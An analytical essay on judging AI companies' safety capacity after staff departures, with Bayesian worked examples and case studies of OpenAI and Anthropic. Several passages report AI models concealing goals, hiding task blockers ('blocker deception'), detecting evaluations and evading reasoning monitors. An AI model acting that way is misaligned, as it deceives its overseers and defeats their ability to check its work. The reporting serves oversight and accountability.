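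A company can also improve its result with one dishonest entry. If it falsely lists B as A's deputy for release recommendations, its average rises to a perfect 1.00. If A then leaves, the average is 0.75 and the lowest task score is 0.5, so the report no longer shows the most serious gap. The assessor should check the second name listed for a task more carefully than the fourth, starting with the tasks that would have nobody left after a departure if that name were false.

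The four routine chores that inflated the truck factor would also raise the average, to 0.95 with A and 0.80 without her. The weakest task would still score 0.5 with her and 0 without her. To raise the lowest score, the company would have to train someone, falsely claim to have a deputy, or hide the task by merging it with another. An assessor can detect a merger by comparing the list of tasks with last year's.

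### Whether two assessors would agree

A score is of little use if it depends mainly on who did the scoring. Investors already have this problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG rating agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at over 0.9.

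The researchers also worked out where the disagreement came from. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it, as when one agency judges a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from differences in what the agencies covered, and only 6% from differences in how they weighted each topic. The researchers found signs of a halo effect as well.

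For safety capacity, this suggests that arguing about weights is mostly a waste of time. Two assessors who use the same scorecard agree on what to cover, but they can still disagree about whether F can run the monitoring. If one accepts F and H as deputies and the other doesn't, their different standards of proof alone will lead them to give the invented company 0.92 and 0.75.

At least two people should therefore score each company independently and publish every row on which they differ, with their reasons. If they disagree about many rows, they need a clearer standard before anyone compares companies. Agreement doesn't prove the scores are right, because both assessors may have trusted an inaccurate list of deputies from the company.

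### Whether the score predicts anything

The scorecard would be more credible if companies with low scores went on to miss more dangers. Nobody seems to have checked whether AI companies do. The closest evidence comes from research on "safety climate," which is how strongly employees believe that their organization values safety. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, mostly in workplaces such as factories and hospitals.

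In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies. Of the factors they examined, a work group's shared view of safety had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. This is a good reason to ask the staff and compare answers across a whole team instead of relying on one person's opinion.

In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt think less of their employer's safety, so some of these surveys' apparent ability to predict injuries may come from accidents that had already happened. The link between safety climate and later injuries also got weaker over longer periods.

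An assessor who surveyed OpenAI's staff just after the Hugging Face break-in would have the same problem. Low scores might reflect the break-in, and she couldn't tell from them whether another was likely. She should record the date of the last serious incident next to any survey result and repeat the survey at least once a year. If she has room for only a few questions, she should ask about managers' commitment to safety, which Beus and colleagues found predicted injuries most reliably.

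Injuries are also common enough to count, whereas an AI company may go years without a catastrophe that its tests should have prevented. But a score could be checked against smaller failures. Before each departure, the assessor would record how many of the remaining staff could do each of the leaver's tasks. After the next major release, she would record whether each task was late, incomplete or wrong. If tasks that two remaining people could do failed as often as tasks that nobody else could do, the coverage score would not be useful for predicting these failures. One company might provide dozens of tasks to check in a few years.

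### When the procedure itself is bad

Every item on the scorecard rewards a company for practices that outlast the people who began them. But a company can preserve a bad practice as well as a good one. If four people can run a biology test that misses the most dangerous abilities, the task gets full credit, and the company will keep missing those abilities no matter who leaves.

This happened at NASA before the Challenger accident. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time, NASA's formal reviews judged the damage acceptable, and each safe return became a reason to accept more, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. The people involved were mostly following the rules, and a newcomer who learned the procedure would have learned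 to accept the damage too.

Counting the people who can do a safety task doesn't show whether the task detects real dangers, so the assessor has to test that separately. One way is to give the team a model in which someone else has hidden a problem. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, did not. If a company's evaluators fail a fair test of this kind, the task should score 0 even if ten people can do it.

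The assessor should also ask when the company last dropped or replaced a test because it had missed something, and who proposed the change. If only A has ever proposed such a change, the company may keep its tests after she leaves but no longer notice when they stop working. A company that has never made such a change either was very lucky with its first tests or isn't checking what they miss.

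## How to revise an assessment after a departure

Suppose evaluator A resigns from the invented company and posts a letter accusing it of neglecting safety. The coverage table already shows what the company can no longer do. The assessor still has to work out what they can learn from the letter about how the company worked while A was there.

The amount of capacity a company loses is a poor guide to how much an assessor can learn from a departure. Even if A's letter is entirely wrong, the company has still lost its release recommendation. If B resigned instead, with a detailed account of a skipped test, every task would still have someone to do it, but the assessor would have learned something important. The table can't show how far a letter should change her mind, so she needs Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

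### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. To revise them, the assessor multiplies by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

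To turn odds back into a probability, the assessor divides the odds by one plus the odds. A likelihood ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely, a ratio above 1 makes it more likely, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. People often consider only half of the ratio. They note that a careless company would probably lose safety researchers, but overlook that a careful one might lose them just as often.

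The probabilities in this example are all invented. The claim is that a company's safety capacity is sound, meaning that the company, once it fills any gaps in its coverage table, would find a serious danger in a model and hold the model back.

| Event | Probability if sound | Probability if not | Ratio | New odds | Probability that capacity is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1.50 | 0.60 |
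| A resignation with a public safety complaint | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| A second, related resignation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A costly release held back under a successor | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 2.88 | 0.74 |

A close colleague of the first person might well follow her out of either kind of company, so the second resignation has a ratio near 1. An assessor who treated the two resignations as independent would use 0.4 again and get 0.19 instead of 0.32.

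The last step is large because an unsound company would rarely give up revenue for safety. A delay for technical reasons would have a ratio near 1. If the company holds back nothing costly in the same period, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74, and the probability falls from 0.32 to 0.26. The drop is small because even a sound company often has no reason to hold anything back.

#### Counting one effect twice

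Assessors can count the same evidence twice if they treat related resignations as independent. They can make the same mistake with press coverage if they count ten articles about one letter as ten pieces of evidence.

The assessor can also count the same loss twice, once when A leaves and again when her letter mentions it. If A was the only person who could get a release delayed, the company's safety capacity fell the day she left. The assessor should record that loss under decision rights and adjust the probability again only for other information in the letter.

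#### Other inputs

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Start | After first resignation | After second | After held-back release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Lower starting probability | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Higher starting probability | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| First complaint rare at sound companies (ratio 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
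| First complaint common everywhere (ratio 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Delay may have had technical causes (ratio 2) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The final answer ranges from 0.42 to 0.88, so reporting it to two decimal places would overstate its precision. The calculation is still useful because it requires the assessor to write down her assumptions before she knows what result they produce. Two assessors who disagree can then see whether they started from different probabilities or interpreted the resignation differently.

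### What makes a departure informative

Revising an assessment starts with the normal rate of leaving. In the earlier example, each of six senior safety staff had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. Suppose the chance is 20% at an unsound company. Exactly one of the six would then leave in 35% of years at the sound company and 39% at the unsound one. The ratio is 0.9, so one departure lowers a 0.6 probability that the company is sound only to 0.57. Exactly two would leave in 10% and 25% of years, a ratio of 0.4. Two quiet departures in a year can therefore be as informative as one public complaint, if the two people decided independently. If a competitor hired them as a pair, the second departure adds little evidence.

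A departing employee's stated reasons matter a great deal, and the assessor should get them from the employee rather than from a headline. When Rosie Campbell left OpenAI, after a colleague's exit and the closure of her team, she wrote that she could pursue safe AI more effectively from outside. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* acknowledged that she hadn't directly named any problem with OpenAI's safety policies, but still concluded that they fell short of her standards. The closure of her team was better evidence than that inference, and an assessor could check it.

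A complaint is also stronger evidence when it comes from someone who could see the facts. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International, and his work on safety reports put him close to its launches. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would push it to do so. His resignation is therefore evidence about where he thinks the industry is heading, but hardly any evidence about whether Anthropic skips tests.

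The reaction to his post was more informative than the post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Hubinger still leads alignment science there, so he is well placed to know.

Seniority usually brings better access, but titles can mislead. CNN (2026) described Mrinank Sharma as the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, and Anthropic replied that he was neither head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The assessor should find out which tasks the person did.

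Employees who have sold valuable shares can afford to leave for any reason, so their departures are less informative. They can also afford to speak, so their silence may mean a little more. Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. He still holds shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticized both companies.

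A rival offer pushes the ratio towards 1, because somebody who takes one might have left a sound company too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that AI companies struggle to keep elite researchers even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. An attractive offer is less likely to explain why somebody left for a poorly paid job at a nonprofit. A steady flow of researchers in one direction is also more informative than a single move. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. If so, many safety researchers should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and few the other way. An assessor can check this by counting the moves in each direction.

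Dismissals are the hardest departures to interpret, because the company chooses when to act and what reason to give. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that three dismissed workers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. An assessor should ask whether the workers raised their concerns before the company began investigating them, and how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had never complained. Until she knows, she should keep the ratio close to 1.

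### When silence means little

Silence after a departure is some evidence that a company is sound, but it is much weaker evidence if a contract prevents most complaints. Suppose that people who are free to speak complain publicly in 20% of departures from sound companies and 50% from unsound ones. Silence is then 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, times as likely at a sound company as at an unsound one, which raises a 0.6 probability that the company is sound to 0.71. If a contract prevents nine out of ten of those complaints, the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or 1.03, and the probability rises only to 0.61.

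#### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

OpenAI had such contracts until May 2024. According to a Vox report quoted in Willison (2024), its agreement for departing employees barred them for life from criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Because the terms were secret, outsiders didn't know to disregard former employees' silence.

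Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo noted that Altman had reportedly signed some of the documents with these provisions. What he knew hardly matters to an assessor, because a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out.

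On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones unless they were mutual. Senior people were the most likely to have negotiated mutual clauses, so the exception may have covered some of the people who knew the most. According to Gwern's *Is OpenAI OK?*, as of July 2025 the company had not given up its power to stop people from selling their vested equity.

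#### What has changed since

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. In the Summer 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute scored companies from 0 to 10 on whether they state explicitly that such agreements can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google got 9, OpenAI got 7, and the other six companies got 0. Meta has gone to arbitration to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from disparaging it, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

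A high score for a written policy, such as Google's 9, may reveal little about what staff feel able to say. Five months after the Index's cut-off, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that staff at Google DeepMind were challenging a lifelong ban on criticizing the company. Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the ban after people leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones. The ban and the high score are compatible if the policy protects formal reports about safety while the contract forbids all other criticism.

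An employee who leaves without commenting publicly may still have reported concerns to a regulator, and outsiders may never see that report. Two new laws, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, protect certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They also require large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company. Neither provision covers social media posts, which gives employees a reason to report privately instead.

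Ordinary confidentiality duties also remain, so a former evaluator may be free to call a company reckless but not to publish the test result that would prove it. A vague letter is therefore weak evidence either way, since the writer may have no specific facts or may be unable to share them. Fear can also keep people who stay from sharing what they know. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three workers OpenAI dismissed said their firings could have a "chilling" effect on employees.

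The assessor should ask the company for its standard exit agreement, and ask each person who leaves whether any agreement limits what they can say. If someone says publicly that none does, the assessor can give more weight to their later silence, because an agreement is less likely to explain it.

### Alarm or ordinary churn

Some observers treat safety resignations as warnings, while others see them as normal turnover in a competitive industry, magnified by the press. Both views appeared in coverage from February 2026, when several people left AI companies within a few days. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) linked the departures, describing people responsible for keeping AI safe as leaving "over ethical concerns." CNN's account of the same week is more mixed. One OpenAI researcher objected to the company's advertising strategy, Sharma didn't say why he was leaving Anthropic, and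 the reasons of two departing xAI co-founders were unclear. CNN also noted that Silicon Valley is known for high turnover, though it thought the number leaving xAI stood out.

The case for treating departures as a warning is stronger for OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that, according to former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, only about 16 remained of about 30 people working on the safety of future, human-level AI. At the rate of roughly 18% a year that SignalFire's data implied for OpenAI's recruits, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, and the probability of losing 14 or more by chance would be less than one in a thousand. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up," but separate decisions can still have a common cause. His count is one former employee's estimate, and he couldn't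 speak to everyone's reasons.

The two sides disagree mainly about how often a sound company would face a public complaint. Someone who thinks this would almost never happen might put the probability at 0.05, compared with 0.5 for an unsound company. With that ratio of 0.1, shown in the table above, one resignation cuts the probability that the company is sound from 0.6 to 0.13. Someone who expects complaints at any company might put the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.5, and the same resignation would then lower the 0.6 only to about 0.55.

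Company size should narrow this disagreement. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning with a public safety complaint at a sound company, and 0.2% at an unsound one. With 500 employees, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 39% at the sound company and 63% at the unsound one, a ratio of 0.62. With 3,000 employees, the chances are 95% and almost 100%, a ratio of 0.95. As AI companies grow, a single complaint from anywhere in the company therefore becomes nearly useless as evidence, and the assessor should look at the rate within the safety team instead.

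The press also affects which resignations people hear about. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't indicate whether a warning is true. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Journalists were then presumably more likely to cover the next resignation, so a rise in news stories doesn't show that more people are leaving.

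In an essay written after OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left in 2024, Gwern proposes a good question for such cases, which is whether each day's news better fits a world where OpenAI is fine despite losing many good researchers or one where it is already in irreversible decline. But Gwern expects a declining OpenAI to look glossier and report bigger financial results for years, much as a healthy one would, so most news is about equally likely in both worlds. The essay is mainly about research talent, and the better-informed guess now is that OpenAI was fine in that respect. Nolan reports that OpenAI briefed journalists in September 2026 on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, but that is not evidence about its safety work.

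Ordinary turnover is the better explanation for most single resignations. The exceptions are cases where someone with access to the facts makes a specific complaint, or where the safety team loses people much faster than the company's other technical teams.

### How the Index counts departures

The Future of Life Institute is right to treat safety-related departures as evidence about reporting culture, but its company entries are inconsistent. OpenAI's entry mentions that the company fired the executive Ryan Beiermeister, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature. CNN reported that she called the accusation "absolutely false" and that OpenAI denied her firing was connected to the issues she had raised, but the entry omits both statements.

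The institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. A reviewer should treat this as almost no evidence of a clean record, because none of the three has a published whistleblowing policy and all three scored 0 for protecting safety reports from non-disclosure agreements.

The double weight for evidence from the past 24 months is meant "to reward reforms." Recent events should count for more because managers and policies change, but a fixed cut-off rewards a company for waiting as much as for reforming. Counting back from 3 June 2026, the window begins in early June 2024, so Jan Leike's resignation and the row over exit agreements, both in May 2024, had just dropped to half weight. Both had full weight in the winter edition, so OpenAI's record would look better even if it had done nothing in between.

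Reducing the weight gradually would remove the sudden jump, but reducing it when a company shows that it has fixed the cause would be better still. For example, OpenAI's removal of the exit clauses is a good reason to discount the old agreements, and that reason applied from the day former employees could speak. A complaint that safety work lacked computing power should keep its full weight until somebody shows that the team now gets enough.

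### A timetable of checks

When a key person resigns, an assessor can publish a provisional score at once and say when she will check again. She can't learn everything that day, and she shouldn't adjust the score with every new article.

| When | What to check | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Acting holder | A named stand-in has the same power to block a release | "The team" takes over, or the stand-in can only advise |
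| 30 days | Reporting line and team mandate | The team reports to someone who doesn't run launches, and every task still has an owner | A task has vanished from the mandate |
| 90 days | Published outputs | The latest system card covers the same dangers, with tests run since the departure | The company reuses old results or drops a test without giving a reason |
| 180 days | Decisions under pressure | Records show a costly refusal under the new holder | Executives overrule every objection or change the rules just before a launch |

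The assessor should count the days from when the person loses her powers, which may be weeks before her last day. Thirty days is close to the four-week absence after which ONR expects a risk assessment. A company that releases a major model every three months will usually have released one by day 90 and two by day 180. If a release is due sooner, the assessor should finish the first two checks before it.

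The reporting line deserves its own check because a company can name a capable successor while weakening the post. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research as its head of safety left. An assessor who asked only whether anyone had taken over the role would have missed the merger.

The assessor records some findings in the coverage table and uses others in the calculation. If nobody can run the biology test at day 90, she lowers that task's coverage. If executives overruled the new head of safety and released a model with known gaps, the assessor should treat that as evidence about the company and estimate a likelihood ratio for it. If no difficult decision has come up by day 180, the new holder's authority remains untested, however well the other checks went.

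### When a famous person arrives

The same rules apply when a company hires someone. VKTR reported that Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. His move could remove a name from Anthropic's coverage table immediately, but OpenAI couldn't add him to any row of its own table until he had carried out that task unaided.

The arrival of a respected safety researcher is also weak evidence about the company that hires him. He may have joined because it takes safety seriously, because it doesn't and he hopes to change that, or because the offer was very good. Suppose the probability of attracting such a person is 0.3 for a sound company and 0.2 for an unsound one. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability that the company is sound from 0.6 to 0.69. A hire like this shouldn't be enough to cancel out a well-documented complaint.

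The timetable also works, with little change, for new hires. As soon as a recruit arrives, the assessor asks what he can block and whom he reports to. At 30 days, she asks whether he has the staff and computing power he needs, and at 90, which tasks he has done himself. At 180 days, she looks for a decision that went differently because he objected. If he then leaves without having done any task alone or stopped anything, the company has lost no capacity, and the assessor should remove any credit she gave it for hiring him.

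## The method applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

A list of departures doesn't show which safety work stopped, so an assessor should follow each post and team and ask who does its work now. OpenAI's list is much longer than Anthropic's and makes it look as if the company has lost its safety staff several times over. Gizmodo has joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders.

### OpenAI's safety teams

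| Team | Leaders | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Ended in May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Ended in October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Josh Achiam | Ended in February 2026 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Reportedly ended in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | A separate leader for each danger, all under the head of safety |
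| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Moved under a research executive in July 2026 | Same teams, new reporting line |

#### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, also said his team had struggled for computing power. His broader complaint was that safety had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

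OpenAI's promise was weaker than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power the company had in the summer of 2023, which would be only 2% of the total if that total grew tenfold. OpenAI published no yearly amounts and named nobody to check them. Because the promise ran until 2027, the company could say at any point before then that the rest was still to come. An assessor who had asked for one month's record of chips requested and chips received would have found the shortfall long before Leike resigned.

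Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher who counted the departures of 2024, was already worried about OpenAI's changing culture before November 2023. The removal of three safety-focused board members that month convinced him his concern was justified. He told Fortune (2024) that people working mainly on the safety of human-level AI were "being increasingly marginalized," but he also said he couldn't see what happened behind the scenes, so his account is partly inference. The loss of those directors matters regardless of his account, because only the board can reverse a release decision by OpenAI's leadership.

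#### Two teams that advised and explained

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for human-level AI. When Brundage left, he wrote that he would have more impact and independence at a nonprofit, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work. Obsolete's *End of an Era* suggests that the company's plan to become a for-profit business may have influenced the timing. The coverage table concerns the team's task rather than his reasons for leaving. Somebody has to tell executives what the company isn't ready for, and outsiders can't determine who does that now.

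Gizmodo thought that Mission Alignment was probably the successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI described it as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If OpenAI's description is right, the team's seven people neither tested models nor held back releases, and ending the team left no safety task undone. Tech Brew (2026) reported the team's end alongside the resignation of Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she feared it would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. That is a reasonable worry about the company's willingness to follow its rules, but it doesn't identify a task that nobody does any more.

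#### Preparedness without a permanent head

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI formed in late 2023, had the clearest safety task, measuring whether models were becoming catastrophically dangerous. None of its three heads held the job for a year. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. After Candela stepped down in spring 2025, OpenAI spread the work across teams and relied on its Safety Advisory Group, whose leadership rotates. Nobody seems to have held the title of Head of Preparedness again until Scandinaro arrived in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5 during that gap.

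Scandinaro held the post for about five months. The Next Web reports that he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI says the team still exists and that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain.

A good argument for this arrangement is that specialists who sit with the engineers can act on what they find, while a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. But each specialist may be the only person who understands her area, and Jain may be the only one who sees all three areas. An assessor would want the company to name a second person who could do each of those four jobs.

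The framework named after the team has outlasted all of the team's heads. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, and still used its danger levels in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company rated both of its new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers. This is institutional capacity, since successive people have applied the same categories. However, the rules have become less strict, because the second version lets OpenAI relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

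### A new head of safety

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. When he left in July 2026, research chief Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took a new post as vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

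Chen told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to put the people who build models and the people who check them under one executive, but it is also a reason to keep them apart, because a faster schedule puts more pressure on the checkers.

The timetable for checks after a departure gives mixed results for OpenAI. The company named a stand-in at once, though outsiders don't know whether Jain had all of Heidecke's powers. At 30 days, the reporting line and the reported breakup of Preparedness were both warning signs. By 18 August, a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety," without "interim." She may have received the permanent post, or the spokesperson may have been using shorthand. The difference matters because an executive can remove an interim head just by finishing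 the search for a permanent one.

#### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

About 80 days after the reorganization, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

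This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's safety office can work without its former head. The tests and standards were in place, somebody applied them to a flagship product, and the company gave up a planned launch without Heidecke there to insist on it. Jain also had less job security than Heidecke, at least at first, so she had more to lose by objecting.

The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI published a record showing that Jain's office asked for the block before the executives decided. Sam Altman may have wanted to stop the launch himself. He had just backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in. If Altman already agreed with Jain, her office didn't have to overcome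 any resistance.

The earlier example assumed that a successor would win a serious argument 80% of the time if the power belonged to her office and 20% of the time if it had belonged to her predecessor. In the autumn of 2026, even a head of safety with no real power might have won 60% of the time, because the chief executive was unusually receptive. If that guess replaces the 20%, Jain's success raises the probability that the power belongs to the office from 50% to only 57%.

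OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced the shelved model, the refusal made customers wait between two and seven weeks longer than planned, which is a real but not enormous delay.

It is less clear what OpenAI fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the last flagship the company had released, but scored about the same on most alignment tests. An outsider needs the results for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and the standard each had to meet, to tell whether the new model passed the test that the old one failed or whether somebody changed the standard.

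### Three dismissals and a resignation

By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

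Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

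These accounts disagree about motive but not necessarily about events. Korbak could have told METR something that a company rule prohibited, and the rule could have been too strict for someone whose job was to help an outside investigator. To judge this, an assessor would need to see the rule, the message and examples of what other employees had shared with METR without punishment.

The assessor can deal with the lost tasks without settling the dispute. Someone else needs to take over Korbak's communication with METR and Balesni's work with other companies. METR's report on OpenAI's internal monitoring still came out later in October, but METR had done the testing in July and August, so the next outside investigation will be a better test, especially if employees have become afraid to answer questions. The three sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, so the assessor should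 also ask whether any of those groups investigated and what it decided.

#### What David Robinson left behind

Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and reportedly led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as its models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

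One of his criticisms is easy to check. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could answer by saying how many such people it employs and what they do. If it employs none, it has a skill gap that existed before he left.

Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees, partly because OpenAI has hired so quickly. This means very few people there are likely to remember why the company adopted an older safety rule.

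OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, which gives the first part of the reply some support. But the reply doesn't address Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider big changes, let alone make them. Chen's reason for the July reorganization supports Robinson's point that launches had become more frequent. They disagree about whether the company still takes enough care at that speed.

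#### The first major system card after he left

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced who took over Robinson's work. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, says he "previously led" transparency work, so he may have handed some of it over before he resigned. The system card for GPT-6.2, published 45 days after the news of his departure, gives some indication of how well others can do that work.

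OpenAI still covers the same three areas of danger in that card and lists separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. The card also has a change log and sections on safeguards and internal use of the models. One section covers "blocker deception," in which a model doesn't mention that something, such as a missing file, stopped it from doing its work. OpenAI reported that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests.

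Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted other unwelcome results in the card. Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He skipped many parts because they looked exactly as he expected.

Somebody at OpenAI can therefore produce a detailed system card without Robinson and include results that embarrass the company. This is good evidence that coverage is at least one person. It doesn't show that a second person could do the work, or that the new author would notice everything Robinson would have. An assessor should compare the new card test by test with the one for GPT-6 Astra and ask about anything that has disappeared.

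The framework is a bigger concern because OpenAI is rewriting it just after losing the man who reportedly led the drafting of the current version. The test described earlier, in which a successor explains past changes to the framework, would show whether the new authors know why each rule exists.

OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* page on 9 November. An outsider should grade this as "stated" until there is a record of somebody using it to stop an important workload.

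### Anthropic's departures and weaker promises

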